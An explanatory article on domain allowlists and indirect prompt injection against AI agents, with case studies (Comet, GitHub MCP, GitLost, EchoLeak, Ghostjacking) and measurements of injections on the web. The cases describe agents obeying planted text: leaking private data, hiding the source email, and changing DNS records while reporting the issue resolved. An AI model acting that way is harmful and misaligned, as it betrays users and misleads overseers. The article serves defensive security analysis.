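# Allowlisted sources and trusted-content assumptions in AI agent deployments

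## What an allowlist restricts and the argument built on it

An AI agent is a model that reads material and takes actions through tools, such as browsing web pages, running commands, editing files or sending messages on someone's behalf. Organisations that deploy agents often restrict them with an allowlist, which names the only domains, code repositories or document stores an agent may use. A software company might let a coding agent reach only the company's own repositories and the official manual for its programming language. Organisations then often argue that because the agent reads only approved sources, it will encounter little or no hostile text.

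The hostile text they worry about most is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model obeys. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only writes text that the system later processes.

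Older software had a similar fault, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fix it properly because a database can keep commands and data apart. David C argues that language models offer no such separation. A model receives its instructions and the candidate's CV as a single run of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts what comes next. The fault may therefore never go away completely, and an attacker could do as much damage through it as with direct access to the agent's tools.

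Filters that look for suspicious wording also struggle because the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate command. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, imagine a document containing a request to send a finished report to a certain address. The request is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but just part of the document's content if the user asked for a summary, and the wording alone doesn't show which. A large part of the appeal of a list of approved hostnames is that it avoids this problem, because it involves no judgement about meaning.

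### One list, two claims

An allowlist works outside the model. According to Anthropic, a shell command run on Linux in the local sandbox of Claude Code, its coding agent, has no direct route to the network. The command can connect only through a proxy, a relay program on the same machine that compares the hostname of each connection with the list. The model can try to visit any site, but if the operator has turned on a strict setting, connections to unlisted sites fail. Otherwise, the command waits for a decision, normally from the user. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, uses a similar design for its agent sandboxes. According to Docker's *Local policy*, every outbound TCP request, including web traffic, passes through a proxy that checks it against the rules.

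The proxy mostly checks the name of the site being contacted. By default, Anthropic's version does not decrypt traffic, so it relies on the hostname alone and does not examine the page coming back or the data going out. Docker's rules can also match the path of a web address. Neither product's rules cover who wrote the text at that address.

A web connection also carries data out in the request and brings text in with the response, so a rule that allows or blocks the connection does so for both. People therefore credit a single allowlist with two different protections. The inbound claim is that it limits what hostile text reaches the agent, and the outbound claim is that it limits where a hijacked agent can send data or connect.

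Either claim can be true without the other. An agent that summarises customer emails in a sandbox with no network access reads text written by strangers but cannot send anything out. Another agent might read only one carefully edited manual but be able to post to any address on the internet.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for the cloud version of its Codex coding agent, includes an example in which the outbound claim holds but the inbound claim fails, though OpenAI doesn't present it that way. A user asks Codex to fix a bug reported in a GitHub issue, and the issue's text contains instructions that lead the agent to send its latest commit message to an outside server. GitHub's domain is on OpenAI's ready-made allowlist, so with that list switched on, the agent could still read the hostile issue. The leak would fail because the receiving server is not on the list.

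Some vendors claim only that their restrictions limit what an agent can send out. GitHub describes the firewall around its Copilot cloud agent as a way to manage the risk of code or other sensitive information leaking to remote locations. It lists malicious instructions given to Copilot as one possible cause, so its reasoning allows for an agent that has already read hostile text. David C similarly prioritizes fixed limits on a system's actions over efforts to keep malicious content away from the model.

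The outbound claim is also easier to test, because a tester can count blocked connections. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through their own web requests, found that a domain allowlist blocked 100% of traffic to clearly external attacker domains. Blocking this traffic matters because the leaks are hard to notice. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless because the leak happened in a tool call. The study also notes that attackers can route data through compromised legitimate domains or redirects on trusted sites, so the 100% figure covers only the simplest kind of destination. Counting connections can't settle the inbound claim, because whether an allowed page carries an attacker's words depends on who can write there.

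Vendors do make inbound claims in their documentation, sometimes modest ones. When Codex runs on a user's own machine, its web search by default uses an index of pages that OpenAI maintains instead of the live web. OpenAI says in *Agent approvals & security* that this reduces exposure to prompt injection from arbitrary live content, and in the same sentence tells users to keep treating the results as untrusted.

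### What the products allow by default

Vendors set very different defaults for internet access. OpenAI keeps internet access off for the Codex cloud agent until someone enables it. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes unrestricted access as the default for Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents in hosted containers, and advises customers to switch to an explicit list of allowed hosts for production.

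| Product | Before anyone changes a setting | What the operator can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud (OpenAI) | No internet for the agent; full internet for the setup scripts that run first | An empty list, a "Common dependencies" list of 71 domains, or all domains; an optional limit on request types |
| Codex on the user's machine (OpenAI) | No network for commands; web search from an index | Network access with or without domain rules; indexed, live or no search |
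| Claude Code cloud sessions (Anthropic) | Package registries and other domains on a default list | No access, a limited list, or full access |
| Claude Code local sandbox (Anthropic) | Sandbox off; once on, an empty list and a prompt for each new host | Domains approved in advance; a strict mode that refuses all others without asking |
| Claude Managed Agents (Anthropic) | Unrestricted, apart from a safety blocklist | Named hosts only, with package registries as an optional extra |
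| Docker sandboxes (Docker) | The user picks a preset at the start | Open, Balanced or Locked Down |
| Copilot cloud agent (GitHub) | Firewall on, with a recommended list | Extra entries for an organisation or a repository; firewall off |

The ready-made lists centre on package registries, the public stores from which programmers download other people's code, and several add code-hosting sites and cloud services. Docker's Balanced preset blocks everything outside a baseline of this sort, while Locked Down starts with no baseline at all. Kiro's *Internet Access*, the documentation for another coding agent, describes a similar range of settings, with "Common dependencies" in the middle. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, looked at the Codex version in June 2025 and thought it sensible to keep access off by default and offer a domain list to those who turn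 it on.

The argument is sensible, but domains get onto these lists because they are useful for building software. OpenAI describes its 71 as domains that people commonly access for downloading and building dependencies, and GitHub's recommended list exists so that the agent can download dependencies. Neither company vouches for the text those domains serve, and Anthropic tells users of its local sandbox that they are responsible for allowing only trusted domains.

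One product label used to blur this distinction. In July 2026 the default network setting for Claude Code's cloud sessions was called "Trusted", and Anthropic described it as covering package registries, GitHub and cloud SDKs (toolkits for cloud services). By late November the same default was called "Limited", with a ticked box marked "Allow package managers", and environments saved under the old name kept the same hosts. The new name describes the setting better. Risk assessments from that summer that include the phrase "the agent has trusted network access only" repeat the setting's name, and should be revised to state what it allowed.

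An operator can restrict Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. This narrows the ways the agent can send data, because it blocks methods such as POST, which submits data to a site. The restriction does not support the claim about inbound content, because the agent still uses GET to fetch the pages it reads.

Users may also be able to approve requests that an allowlist doesn't cover. Under Docker's Balanced and Locked Down presets, a request that no rule matches waits for the user's approval, and Claude Code's local sandbox does much the same by default. The agent can therefore reach the listed destinations plus whatever a busy user has approved. Some traffic bypasses the list altogether, such as GitHub traffic and connectors to outside tools in Claude Code's cloud sessions. An export of the rules in force on the day therefore gives a reviewer much better evidence than the name of the preset.

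### The strongest argument for a short list

Preset allowlists are long because they have to suit everybody. An organisation that builds an agent for one job can use a much shorter list, as Vardanyan (2025) argues forcefully in *Building Browser Agents*. Vardanyan founded FillApp, which makes a browser agent, and draws on a year of running one in production on users' logged-in accounts.

The argument is that security decisions should be made in ordinary code rather than by models, because the alternatives are inadequate. Models cannot reliably distinguish a user's commands from commands embedded in a page. Prompting a model to be careful will sometimes fail, and even a 1% failure rate is too high for an agent with access to a bank account. Asking the user to approve each step produces what Vardanyan calls "permission overload", and people start clicking yes without looking. A second model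 that screens incoming text has to read the same hostile text and may be manipulated by it too.

For browsing, that means a strict domain list. Vardanyan's example is an agent that only extracts data from a customer database and updates Salesforce, so it should be able to reach only those two systems. The agent then cannot visit an attacker's site or send data to a third party's server, "regardless of any injected instructions it might encounter". Vardanyan would also keep the agent's permissions narrow, so that a successful attack does limited harm. For example, an agent that researches people on LinkedIn would have access to LinkedIn and public search, but not to email or internal files.

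An attacker can reach an agent that browses the whole web by publishing a page and waiting for the agent to read it, but to reach the two-site agent, they must first find a way to put text into the customer database or Salesforce. More sophisticated injections don't weaken the allowlist's restriction, because it doesn't depend on recognising injections. A person can also investigate two entries properly, which would be difficult with 71.

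Still, Vardanyan supports the list by reasoning about its design. The paper's evaluation, in which the agent completed 45 of 53 challenges on the WebGames benchmark, measures task completion, not resistance to attack. The promise also covers only where the agent can go and where it can send data. The agent might still encounter injected instructions, and Vardanyan says elsewhere in the paper that attackers can hide commands in "the dynamic content of trusted websites". A customer database could contain such commands, since customers may have written part of it. The two-site agent cannot visit an attacker's page, but the list alone doesn't prevent an attacker's instructions from reaching it through one of the approved sites.

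### Four premises, any of which can fail

Suppose a company runs a support agent that answers its engineers' questions about the company's code, looks up error messages and proposes fixes. The agent is allowed to read five sources: the company wiki, the ticket queue, github.com, docs.python.org (the official Python documentation) and the npm registry (a public store of JavaScript packages). It can run commands in a sandbox, comment on tickets and open pull requests (proposed code changes). In the deployment review, the team treats prompt injection as a solved problem, writing that the agent "reads only trusted sources".

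To get from the list to that conclusion, the team needs four things to be true:

1. Enforcement: the agent can reach only what is on the list.
2. Control: the party that the company approved still runs each listed name.
3. Authorship: people the company vouches for wrote or checked everything that a listed source serves.
4. Good faith: the people who can write to a listed source will not use that access to attack.

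Together, the four premises give the team the conclusion it wants. Any text the agent reads came from a listed name, the approved party runs that name, people the company vouches for wrote or checked the text, and those people aren't attackers. But each premise builds on the one before it, so the argument fails if any one of them is false.

The argument assumes that the allowlist is enforced. If the support agent also has a web-search tool that the list doesn't restrict, the agent can read pages from anywhere. The other premises might be true of the five approved sources, but they wouldn't apply to those pages.

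An allowlist fails when someone else gains control of an approved hostname. A domain can lapse and a stranger can register it. *Silent Egress* also raises the possibility that an attacker could take over a forgotten subdomain. Because the proxy compares hostnames and the hostname hasn't changed, it allows the connection.

A site can carry hostile text even when its rightful owner controls it, because other people may write some of its content. GitHub runs github.com, but whoever opens an issue writes its text. The hostile issue in OpenAI's example therefore requires neither a break-in nor dishonesty by GitHub. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes who controls a site from who writes its content. It assumes that site owners are honest but still treats parts of their pages as untrusted.

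It is also easy to assume, without checking, that only trusted people can write to a source. *Trident* (2026), a design for securing agents that use tools, treats every source as untrusted unless an administrator declares otherwise. The administrator may declare a whole source trusted, such as an internal directory, "when no attacker can write to it", and the design assumes that such declarations are sound. That is reasonable, since every security design has to start from some assumptions, but it leaves the administrator with the hard task of knowing who can write to the directory. Quite possibly, nobody at the invented company could say without checking who can write to the ticket queue.

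The assumption that trusted sources act in good faith fails when the attacker is one of them. Chang and colleagues describe a system that treats email from colleagues as trusted and email from outsiders as untrusted. An attacker inside the organisation sends a malicious instruction, and the agent reads it as trusted content while summarising the inbox. The label can make the attack more likely to succeed, because a defence that restricts only untrusted input will not restrict this message. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which lists source restrictions as one control among several, also warns that an attack may come from a source the workflow normally trusts.

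The premises also have to hold for every entry, so longer lists are harder to justify. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure of the authorship premise for each domain, and the doubts are independent. The chance that the premise holds for all of them is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, for five sources, and 0.99⁷¹, or about 49%, for the 71 domains of the Codex preset. The 99% is made up, and real doubts would be concentrated on a few entries such as github.com, but the calculation supports keeping the list short, as in Vardanyan's two-site agent.

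A team can set out this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The claim about hostile text would sit near the top, with the four premises beneath it. Each premise would have its own evidence, since a log of blocked connections supports the premise about enforcement but has no bearing on who edits the wiki. The team would also record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and must either answer each one or accept it as a remaining risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example that sorts its defeaters by the part of the case each one targets. One of them, that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, is rated high and marked "Acknowledged, unresolved".

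That paper warns against taking an open defeater as evidence that the case will fail. The warning is reasonable for the paper's own example, where several safeguards can compensate for one another. If the team leaves "strangers can open issues on github.com" unanswered as an objection to the authorship premise, however, better evidence for the enforcement or control premises cannot make up for it, because the four premises don't compensate for one another. The team then has to narrow or drop the inbound claim. The outbound claim may well still hold, since it never depended on who wrote the issue.

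## Finding out who can write on an approved website

The authorship premise fails on many respectable websites because a domain name identifies the host of a page, not its author. On a newspaper's site, journalists write the articles, readers write the comments, advertisers supply the text of their ads, and an outside company may run the chat box. All of this can reach an agent under the newspaper's domain name. A strict allowlist will block the chat box if the browser fetches it from the supplier's domain, but if the newspaper's server builds the supplier's text into the page first, the proxy can check only the newspaper's domain.

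Forums, job boards and marketplaces consist almost entirely of content written by their users, as do hosting services that give every customer a page or subdomain. An allowlist entry that covers all of a hosting service's subdomains admits content from every customer, including those who have just signed up.

Reputation services don't solve this problem. *AI Injection Attacks*, a post by a Microsoft employee who works on the company's SmartScreen service, considers whether agents could visit only "known good" sites. SmartScreen blocks dangerous sites but has no list of trustworthy ones. Its closest equivalent is a list of high-traffic sites that are unlikely to host phishing, malware or tech scams, and many of those sites carry comments, advertisements and snippets of text from elsewhere.

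Sometimes the user wants the agent to read what strangers have written. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a set of security tests for web agents, includes a task in which the user asks the agent to read recent comments on a product and post a review that reflects them. One of those comments contains hostile text, disguised as a safety alert and written to make the agent damage the seller's rating. If an operator blocked the comments, the agent couldn't do the task.

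### A Reddit comment and a GitHub issue

In *Agentic Browser Security* (2025), Chaikin and Kaul Sahib of the browser company Brave describe a test of Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant from the search company Perplexity. They put instructions in a single comment on a Reddit post, hidden behind a spoiler tag. A user who was logged in to Gmail then opened the post and clicked the button that asks the assistant for a summary.

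After the user clicked the button, the assistant followed the instructions in the comment with no further input from the user. It looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, read a one-time login code in their Gmail, and posted both as a reply on Reddit. An attacker could have used them to take over the Perplexity account.

The attack worked because Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating the user's request from the page's text. The demonstration was a single proof of concept, so it gives no success rate. The attack needed only Reddit, Gmail and Perplexity's own site, and a browser assistant's allowlist could easily include all three. With that allowlist in place, the attack would have run unchanged, since even the stolen code left through Reddit.

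Perplexity had a first fix ready two days after Brave's report, but Brave retested it and found it incomplete. A test on August 13 suggested that the vulnerability was fixed. Brave published its findings on August 20, then added a note that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later account of the same research, reports several further disclosures and calls the problem industry-wide. Perplexity had also hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test Comet before launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that extracted private information from Gmail, and traces the flaws to the same failure to treat outside content as untrusted.

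Perplexity now treats all web content as untrusted, according to CIOL's *Perplexity Introduces BrowseSafe to Secure AI Browsing from Hidden Threats*. In effect, it no longer relies on assumptions about who wrote a website's content. It scans content, limits the assistant's tools and asks the user to confirm sensitive actions. The Decoder reports, from Perplexity's figures, that three harmless passages that resemble prompts can cut the scanner's detection accuracy from 90% to 81%.

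The Comet attack crossed several sites, but the attack in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, needed only GitHub. The researchers connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, to GitHub's official MCP server, a connector that lets agents read and change things on GitHub. The test account had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue in a public repository, so the researchers planted their instructions in one. The user then asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

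The agent read the hostile issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each action, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs points out that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

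This again was a single demonstration with prepared data, but it didn't require breaking into GitHub or tampering with its connector. The agent could read both repositories, and anyone could write in one of them. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't fix the problem alone, and advises operators to give an agent access only to the repositories it needs and limit it to one per session. The company sells software that enforces such rules, though an operator can follow much of the advice with ordinary access permissions.

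In August 2025, GitHub began checking agents' calls to public repositories for passwords, keys and similar secrets. Its documentation describes this protection as on by default. The check would have done little for the user in Invariant Labs' test, because a salary doesn't look like an access key. In December 2025, GitHub added a filter, also on by default, that removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. It also introduced an optional "lockdown mode", which withholds from the model any text in public repositories written by people without push access, meaning permission to change the code.

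In July 2026, the security firm Noma found a similar leak in another GitHub product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. The flaw, which Noma called GitLost, could expose private code. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), when someone assigned an issue, the agent read its title and text and could reply with a public comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

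Noma wrote its issue to look like a request from a vice president of sales. The request was in ordinary English, so a filter for hidden characters would have had nothing to remove. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the agent fetched the README, the introductory file, from a private repository and posted its contents publicly. Changing one word of the request was enough to get past GitHub's guardrails against this. Noma suggested adding a warning to the documentation about sharing access keys between repositories, but GitHub hadn't done so when The Next Web published its story.

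Lockdown mode addresses the authorship problem more directly, but it doesn't suit every job. GitHub says teams may leave it off for tasks such as sorting new issues and detecting spam, provided the workflow has other safety controls. Teams that need such workflows can at least test them with the open-source framework from *GitInject* (2026), which creates temporary repositories and attacks agents in real GitHub workflows. Most earlier tests simulated the agent's tools.

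### Drawing up a writer inventory

In both 2025 demonstrations, the fault was visible before any attack. Anybody who asked who could write on the page would have found that the answer was "anyone with an account". A writer inventory is a table that records the answer for every listed source. An operator can draw one up in five steps:

1. List the types of page the agent reads. Logs from a trial run are a better guide than the reason for approving the site, because an agent sent to GitHub for source code may spend most of its time in issue threads. Where one page has several authors, give each part its own row.
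2. Write down who can put text there. Include advertisers, suppliers of embedded widgets, other customers of the same host, and outsiders whose contributions the staff accept.
3. Record whether a writer needs an account and what it takes to get one. A free account that anybody can open in a minute excludes almost nobody. A login that comes with a job excludes most people.
4. Find out whether anyone reviews the text before it appears, and whether they see the finished page or the underlying source. An agent may receive parts of a page that a browser never displays.
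5. Estimate how long hostile text would last. This depends on who would notice it, who could remove it, and whether the agent uses a search index that may keep a copy after the site has deleted the original.

The invented company's support agent reads two public sites that carry prose, github.com and docs.python.org. Their part of the inventory looks like this:

| Site and page type | Who can write there | Account needed? | Review before it appears? | How long hostile text would last |
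|---|---|---|---|---|
| github.com: issues, discussions and comments in public repositories | Any GitHub user, unless the maintainers restrict access | Yes, free | No | Until the author, a maintainer or GitHub deletes it; closing an issue leaves the text readable |
| github.com: pull requests to public repositories | Any GitHub user, unless the maintainers restrict access | Yes, free | No; reviewers decide only what enters the main code | Closing a pull request leaves the text readable |
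| github.com: files in a public repository the company has chosen | People with push access, and outsiders whose changes they accept | Yes | Depends on the repository's rules | Until someone corrects the file; old versions stay in its history |
| github.com: files in any other public repository | The repository's owner, who may be anybody | Yes, free | No | Until the owner or GitHub removes it |
| github.com: wikis in public repositories | People with push access by default; owners can let in all users | Yes | No | Until someone reverses the edit |
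| docs.python.org: English pages | Anyone can propose a change; Python's core developers decide | Yes, a GitHub account | Yes | Until a core developer accepts a correction; pages for retired versions rarely change |
| docs.python.org: translations | Volunteer translation teams | Depends on the team | Depends on the team | Until the team corrects it |

The assumption that trusted people write an approved site's content is false for github.com. This agent is likely to rely on strangers' text there, because an engineer who asks about an error message often finds the answer in an issue that a stranger wrote. Since the allowlist admits the whole hostname, the team has to judge the entry by the least trustworthy part of the site. The company may know and trust the people who maintain its favourite libraries, but strangers can still write in those libraries' issue threads.

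The Python documentation is much better controlled. Readers can't post comments on it, and a change to an English page needs a core developer's approval. The reviewer sees the source of the change, including text that the finished page would hide. The company still has to decide whether to trust developers it has never met and whether to rely on the translations. It could reasonably accept the English pages and leave out the translations if its agent doesn't need them.

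### How much hostile text is already there

An inventory shows who could plant an instruction, but not how often anyone does. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, then used grouping and manual inspection to exclude pages that merely discussed prompt injection. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000.

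Injection rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains, across subjects, and rose sharply beyond the top 100,000. The exceptions were job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services, which had raised rates even among some highly ranked domains. A list of well-known sites therefore probably reduces an agent's chance of encountering an injection as it browses.

Much of that benefit probably comes from avoiding site owners who plant instructions themselves, since owners wrote 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. But third parties wrote the injections on 106 of the 285 hosts (37%). On 81 of these hosts, the injections were in comments or similar posts, and on the other 25 they were in material such as job advertisements. Those 25 hosts accounted for 2,058 affected pages, which shows how many separate contributors a single approved domain can let in.

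Reputable site owners may have their own reasons to write instructions for AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 injections in total after adding two more search services. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyright, and about 3,100 were meant to detect AI visitors, for example on sign-up forms. The copyright messages were concentrated on relatively few hosts, which is consistent with larger publishers posting them. Only 13 injections were meant to extract data. The injections an agent meets today are therefore more likely to disrupt its work than to steal from its user, but it is still hard to call a publisher a "trusted source" if it inserts commands to AI systems into its pages.

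These counts are a lower bound. The search relied on known phrases in text, so it could miss disguised wording, other languages and instructions in images, and Common Crawl holds little content that requires a login. The numbers may also have grown since. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

A low average also doesn't mean that a targeted organisation is safe, because an attacker only needs to reach the pages that its agent reads. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) considers an attacker who wants a product mentioned in AI-written research reports. The attacker can use an ordinary search engine to find user-written pages that keep coming up for a topic, then add to them by commenting on a Reddit thread or editing a Wikipedia article. *Voluntary Servitude*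 (2026) cites measurements by Zhang and colleagues which suggest that agents make this easy. Within one topic, research agents retrieved the same user-written page in up to 48% of queries. When about a dozen words were added to the page, they appeared in 38–51% of the reports that drew on it.

### Agents obey some places more than others

An agent may also follow text more readily in some of the places listed in an inventory than in others. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, tested this by putting the same text in different places. They built 30 long tasks in coding, office work and general tool use, with 36 places where hostile text could appear. They counted an attack only if the agent had read the text, so instructions it never saw weren't counted as ones it resisted.

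The location of an instruction made a large difference in the coding tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed instructions in README or to-do files 2.6 times as often, on average, as the same instructions in code or data files. It obeyed an instruction to make a secret inventory of the computer's files in 86% of cases when the instruction was in the README and 19% when it was in a code file. It never obeyed an instruction to delete a sensitive system file, wherever the instruction appeared. Models may give README files more weight because these files are supposed to tell newcomers how to use a project, but Guo and colleagues measured only behaviour.

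In the tool-use tasks, attacks worked best through reviews and web pages. GPT-4o, now an old model, followed instructions placed there in 55–64% of cases, compared with 19–36% for emails. Instructions at the end of a document succeeded more often than those at the start (51% versus 40%), and on many web pages the comments are at the end.

In the office tasks, GPT-5.4 was somewhat more likely to follow instructions in a comment on GitHub or a message in Slack, a workplace chat service, than in text in Confluence, a company wiki, or Jira, an issue tracker. For a request to spread a phishing notice, the rates ranged from 23% on GitHub to zero in Jira. The gaps were smaller when the team repeated one task 1,440 times with the reading order shuffled. The rates were then 6.9% for Slack, 5.8% for GitHub, 4.1% for Confluence and 1.4% for Jira, with wide margins of error. It would be unwise to approve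 Jira and refuse GitHub on this evidence.

The pattern also changes with the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to hostile text in shared documents and calendar entries than in web pages, and it followed the text in 67% of coding cases overall. GPT-5.6 and two recent Claude models followed it in at most 2.6% of cases in any of the three areas, so for that fixed text, the choice of model mattered far more than where the text appeared.

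An attacker who adapts could still succeed despite those low figures. Guo and colleagues trained another model to write injections, using only GPT-4o as the target, then tested them on GPT-5.4. The injections succeeded in a third of 30 test cases, while three stock attacks failed every time. An operator can use the study to decide which rows of the inventory to examine first, starting with README files from unknown repositories, but not to mark any row as safe.

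### Doesn't moderation take care of this?

Site owners had written four-fifths of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues counted in Common Crawl, so the rates on popular domains may be lower because the owners of those sites plant fewer instructions. Large sites employ moderators and run automatic filters, but moderators don't police the owner. The lower rates therefore aren't clear evidence that large sites catch the injections strangers write.

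Moderators mostly look for spam, abuse and fraud. A comment aimed at an agent doesn't have to look like any of these. *Voluntary Servitude* studies an attack in which each hostile comment is written to pass as a genuine review. The GitLost issue looked like a colleague's request for information. A moderator would have to know what the agent could do to see any harm in that issue.

Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of the injections in their full collection were invisible to a person reading the page. Some were in parts of the response that browsers never display, and others used tricks such as matching the colour of the text to the background. Site owners have more ways to hide text than commenters do, but commenters can hide it too. The spoiler tag in Brave's example was an ordinary Reddit feature. GitHub's MCP server filters hidden text, but an agent that opens the same issue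 in a browser doesn't get that protection.

Searching for suspicious phrases would catch some attacks, but it would also flag many harmless pages. In the Common Crawl sample, 57% of the initial matches were harmless, often because they came from tutorials, documentation or news about prompt injection. Such a filter would work especially poorly on a site for programmers, whose users often discuss these phrases.

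Moderation also tends to happen after publication, and an agent may read a comment within seconds of its being posted. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had gone, some because a listing had expired or a form had changed. An agent that checks a page every morning could read the same injection many times in the three months before that visit. A site's moderation policy therefore belongs in the inventory's column for how long hostile text would last. It counts as review only if someone reads the source of each contribution before it is published.

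## Tracing internal documents and insiders

Strangers can add text to an organisation's wikis, mailboxes and ticket queues without logging in. When a customer emails the help desk, for example, the help-desk software copies the email into the ticket queue, and an AI agent that reads the queue reads the customer's text. Organisations still tend to trust these systems more than any public website, because strangers can't log in to them.

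To check the authorship premise inside a company, a reviewer therefore has to find out who wrote a text before an employee or a program copied it in. Outsiders' text commonly arrives in these ways:

| Internal source | How an outsider's text gets there | Whose name the system shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Anyone who knows the address sends a message | The sender's |
| Customer records | A visitor fills in a public web form, as in ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's AI agents | Often just the form's |
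| Ticket queue | Help-desk software turns an email or chat into a ticket | The customer's, or that of the employee who opened the ticket |
| Calendar | An invitation brings its own title and description | The organiser's |
| Shared files | A supplier sends a document and an employee saves it | The employee's |
| Meeting transcripts | A guest speaks and software writes down the words | The guest's, though a summary may drop it |
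| Logs and alerts | Software records part of what an outsider sent | The software's |

Outside content in a shared drive is easy to miss. If an employee saves a supplier's PDF there, the drive lists the employee as the file's owner. A reviewer who checks only access settings and edit histories will conclude that staff wrote everything in the folder.

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a design for agent memory, cites successful attacks through a less obvious route, calendar invitations. In IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), the security adviser Jeff Brown names fraud alerts, vendor bulletins and phishing mailboxes as other routes. Employees forward suspicious emails to a phishing mailbox, so nearly everything an agent reads while sorting it may be an attack.

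To test the premise that staff write everything, a reviewer can take, say, 50 random items from each source and trace every passage to the person who first wrote it. A single paragraph by a customer disproves the premise. Finding only staff-written text in all 50 items doesn't prove it, because up to about 6% of that source's items could still contain outsiders' text (at 95% confidence).

### EchoLeak

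Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could use it to steal company data by sending one employee an email. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public information. They ran no tests of their own, and their table of defences that would have stopped it is theoretical.

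The attacker in this case had no account at the company and couldn't ask Copilot anything. But Copilot answers questions by searching the user's emails and files for relevant passages and adding them to the model's prompt. Once the attacker's email arrived in the employee's mailbox, Copilot could retrieve it like any other message. The prompt then contained both the attacker's text and confidential company documents, with no firm boundary between them.

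The attack began when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question and the search picked up the email. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put sensitive details from the other material into a web address and used that address for an image in its answer. The employee's application automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, and would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

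Microsoft had defences against each stage, and the attack got past all of them:

- A classifier looked for prompt injections in incoming text. The attacker worded the email as a request to its human reader, and the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise one of the standard ways to write a link.
- An allowlist restricted the domains from which the application could load images. One approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request, so the attacker could use it as a relay.

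The outsider's email also told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so an employee who checked which sources Copilot had used would have found no sign of it.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately. Microsoft had partial fixes by April and completed the repair on its own servers in May. It published an advisory on June 11. According to its text, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw, customers did not need to do anything, and no one had exploited it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

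Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips links of this kind, and embedded images, from incoming outside content. That makes the leak harder, but the outsider's words can still reach the prompt. Reddy and Gujral also mention reports of a new option to stop Copilot from using external communications in certain contexts, which deals with the authorship problem directly. They argue that if Copilot never uses emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, "EchoLeak fails by design". However, Copilot will then miss some useful emails. A company that wants to rely on this option should check that its version of Copilot has it and that it is switched on.

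"Fully mitigated" also refers to one flaw, not to Copilot in general. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw in almost the same words, as command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The one-sentence description doesn't give the attack route, so the new flaw may not have involved email.

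### A blocked request in a firewall log

In August 2026, the Israeli security startup Tenet demonstrated an attack it calls Ghostjacking. Unlike EchoLeak, which required the attacker's message to get through, Ghostjacking works because a firewall blocks the message.

The firewall of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, logs each request it rejects, including text that the sender chose. Tenet wrote this text to look like a security scanner's finding, with a recommended repair. An analyst then asked an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent took the text for a real finding. To fix the supposed problem, it changed the company's DNS records, which direct its web traffic and email, to point to the attacker's domain, and it reported the problem as resolved.

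According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, this was possible because the agent in the demonstration had one connector for reading Cloudflare data and another for changing Cloudflare settings. With only the read connector, it could have written a misleading report but couldn't have moved the domain.

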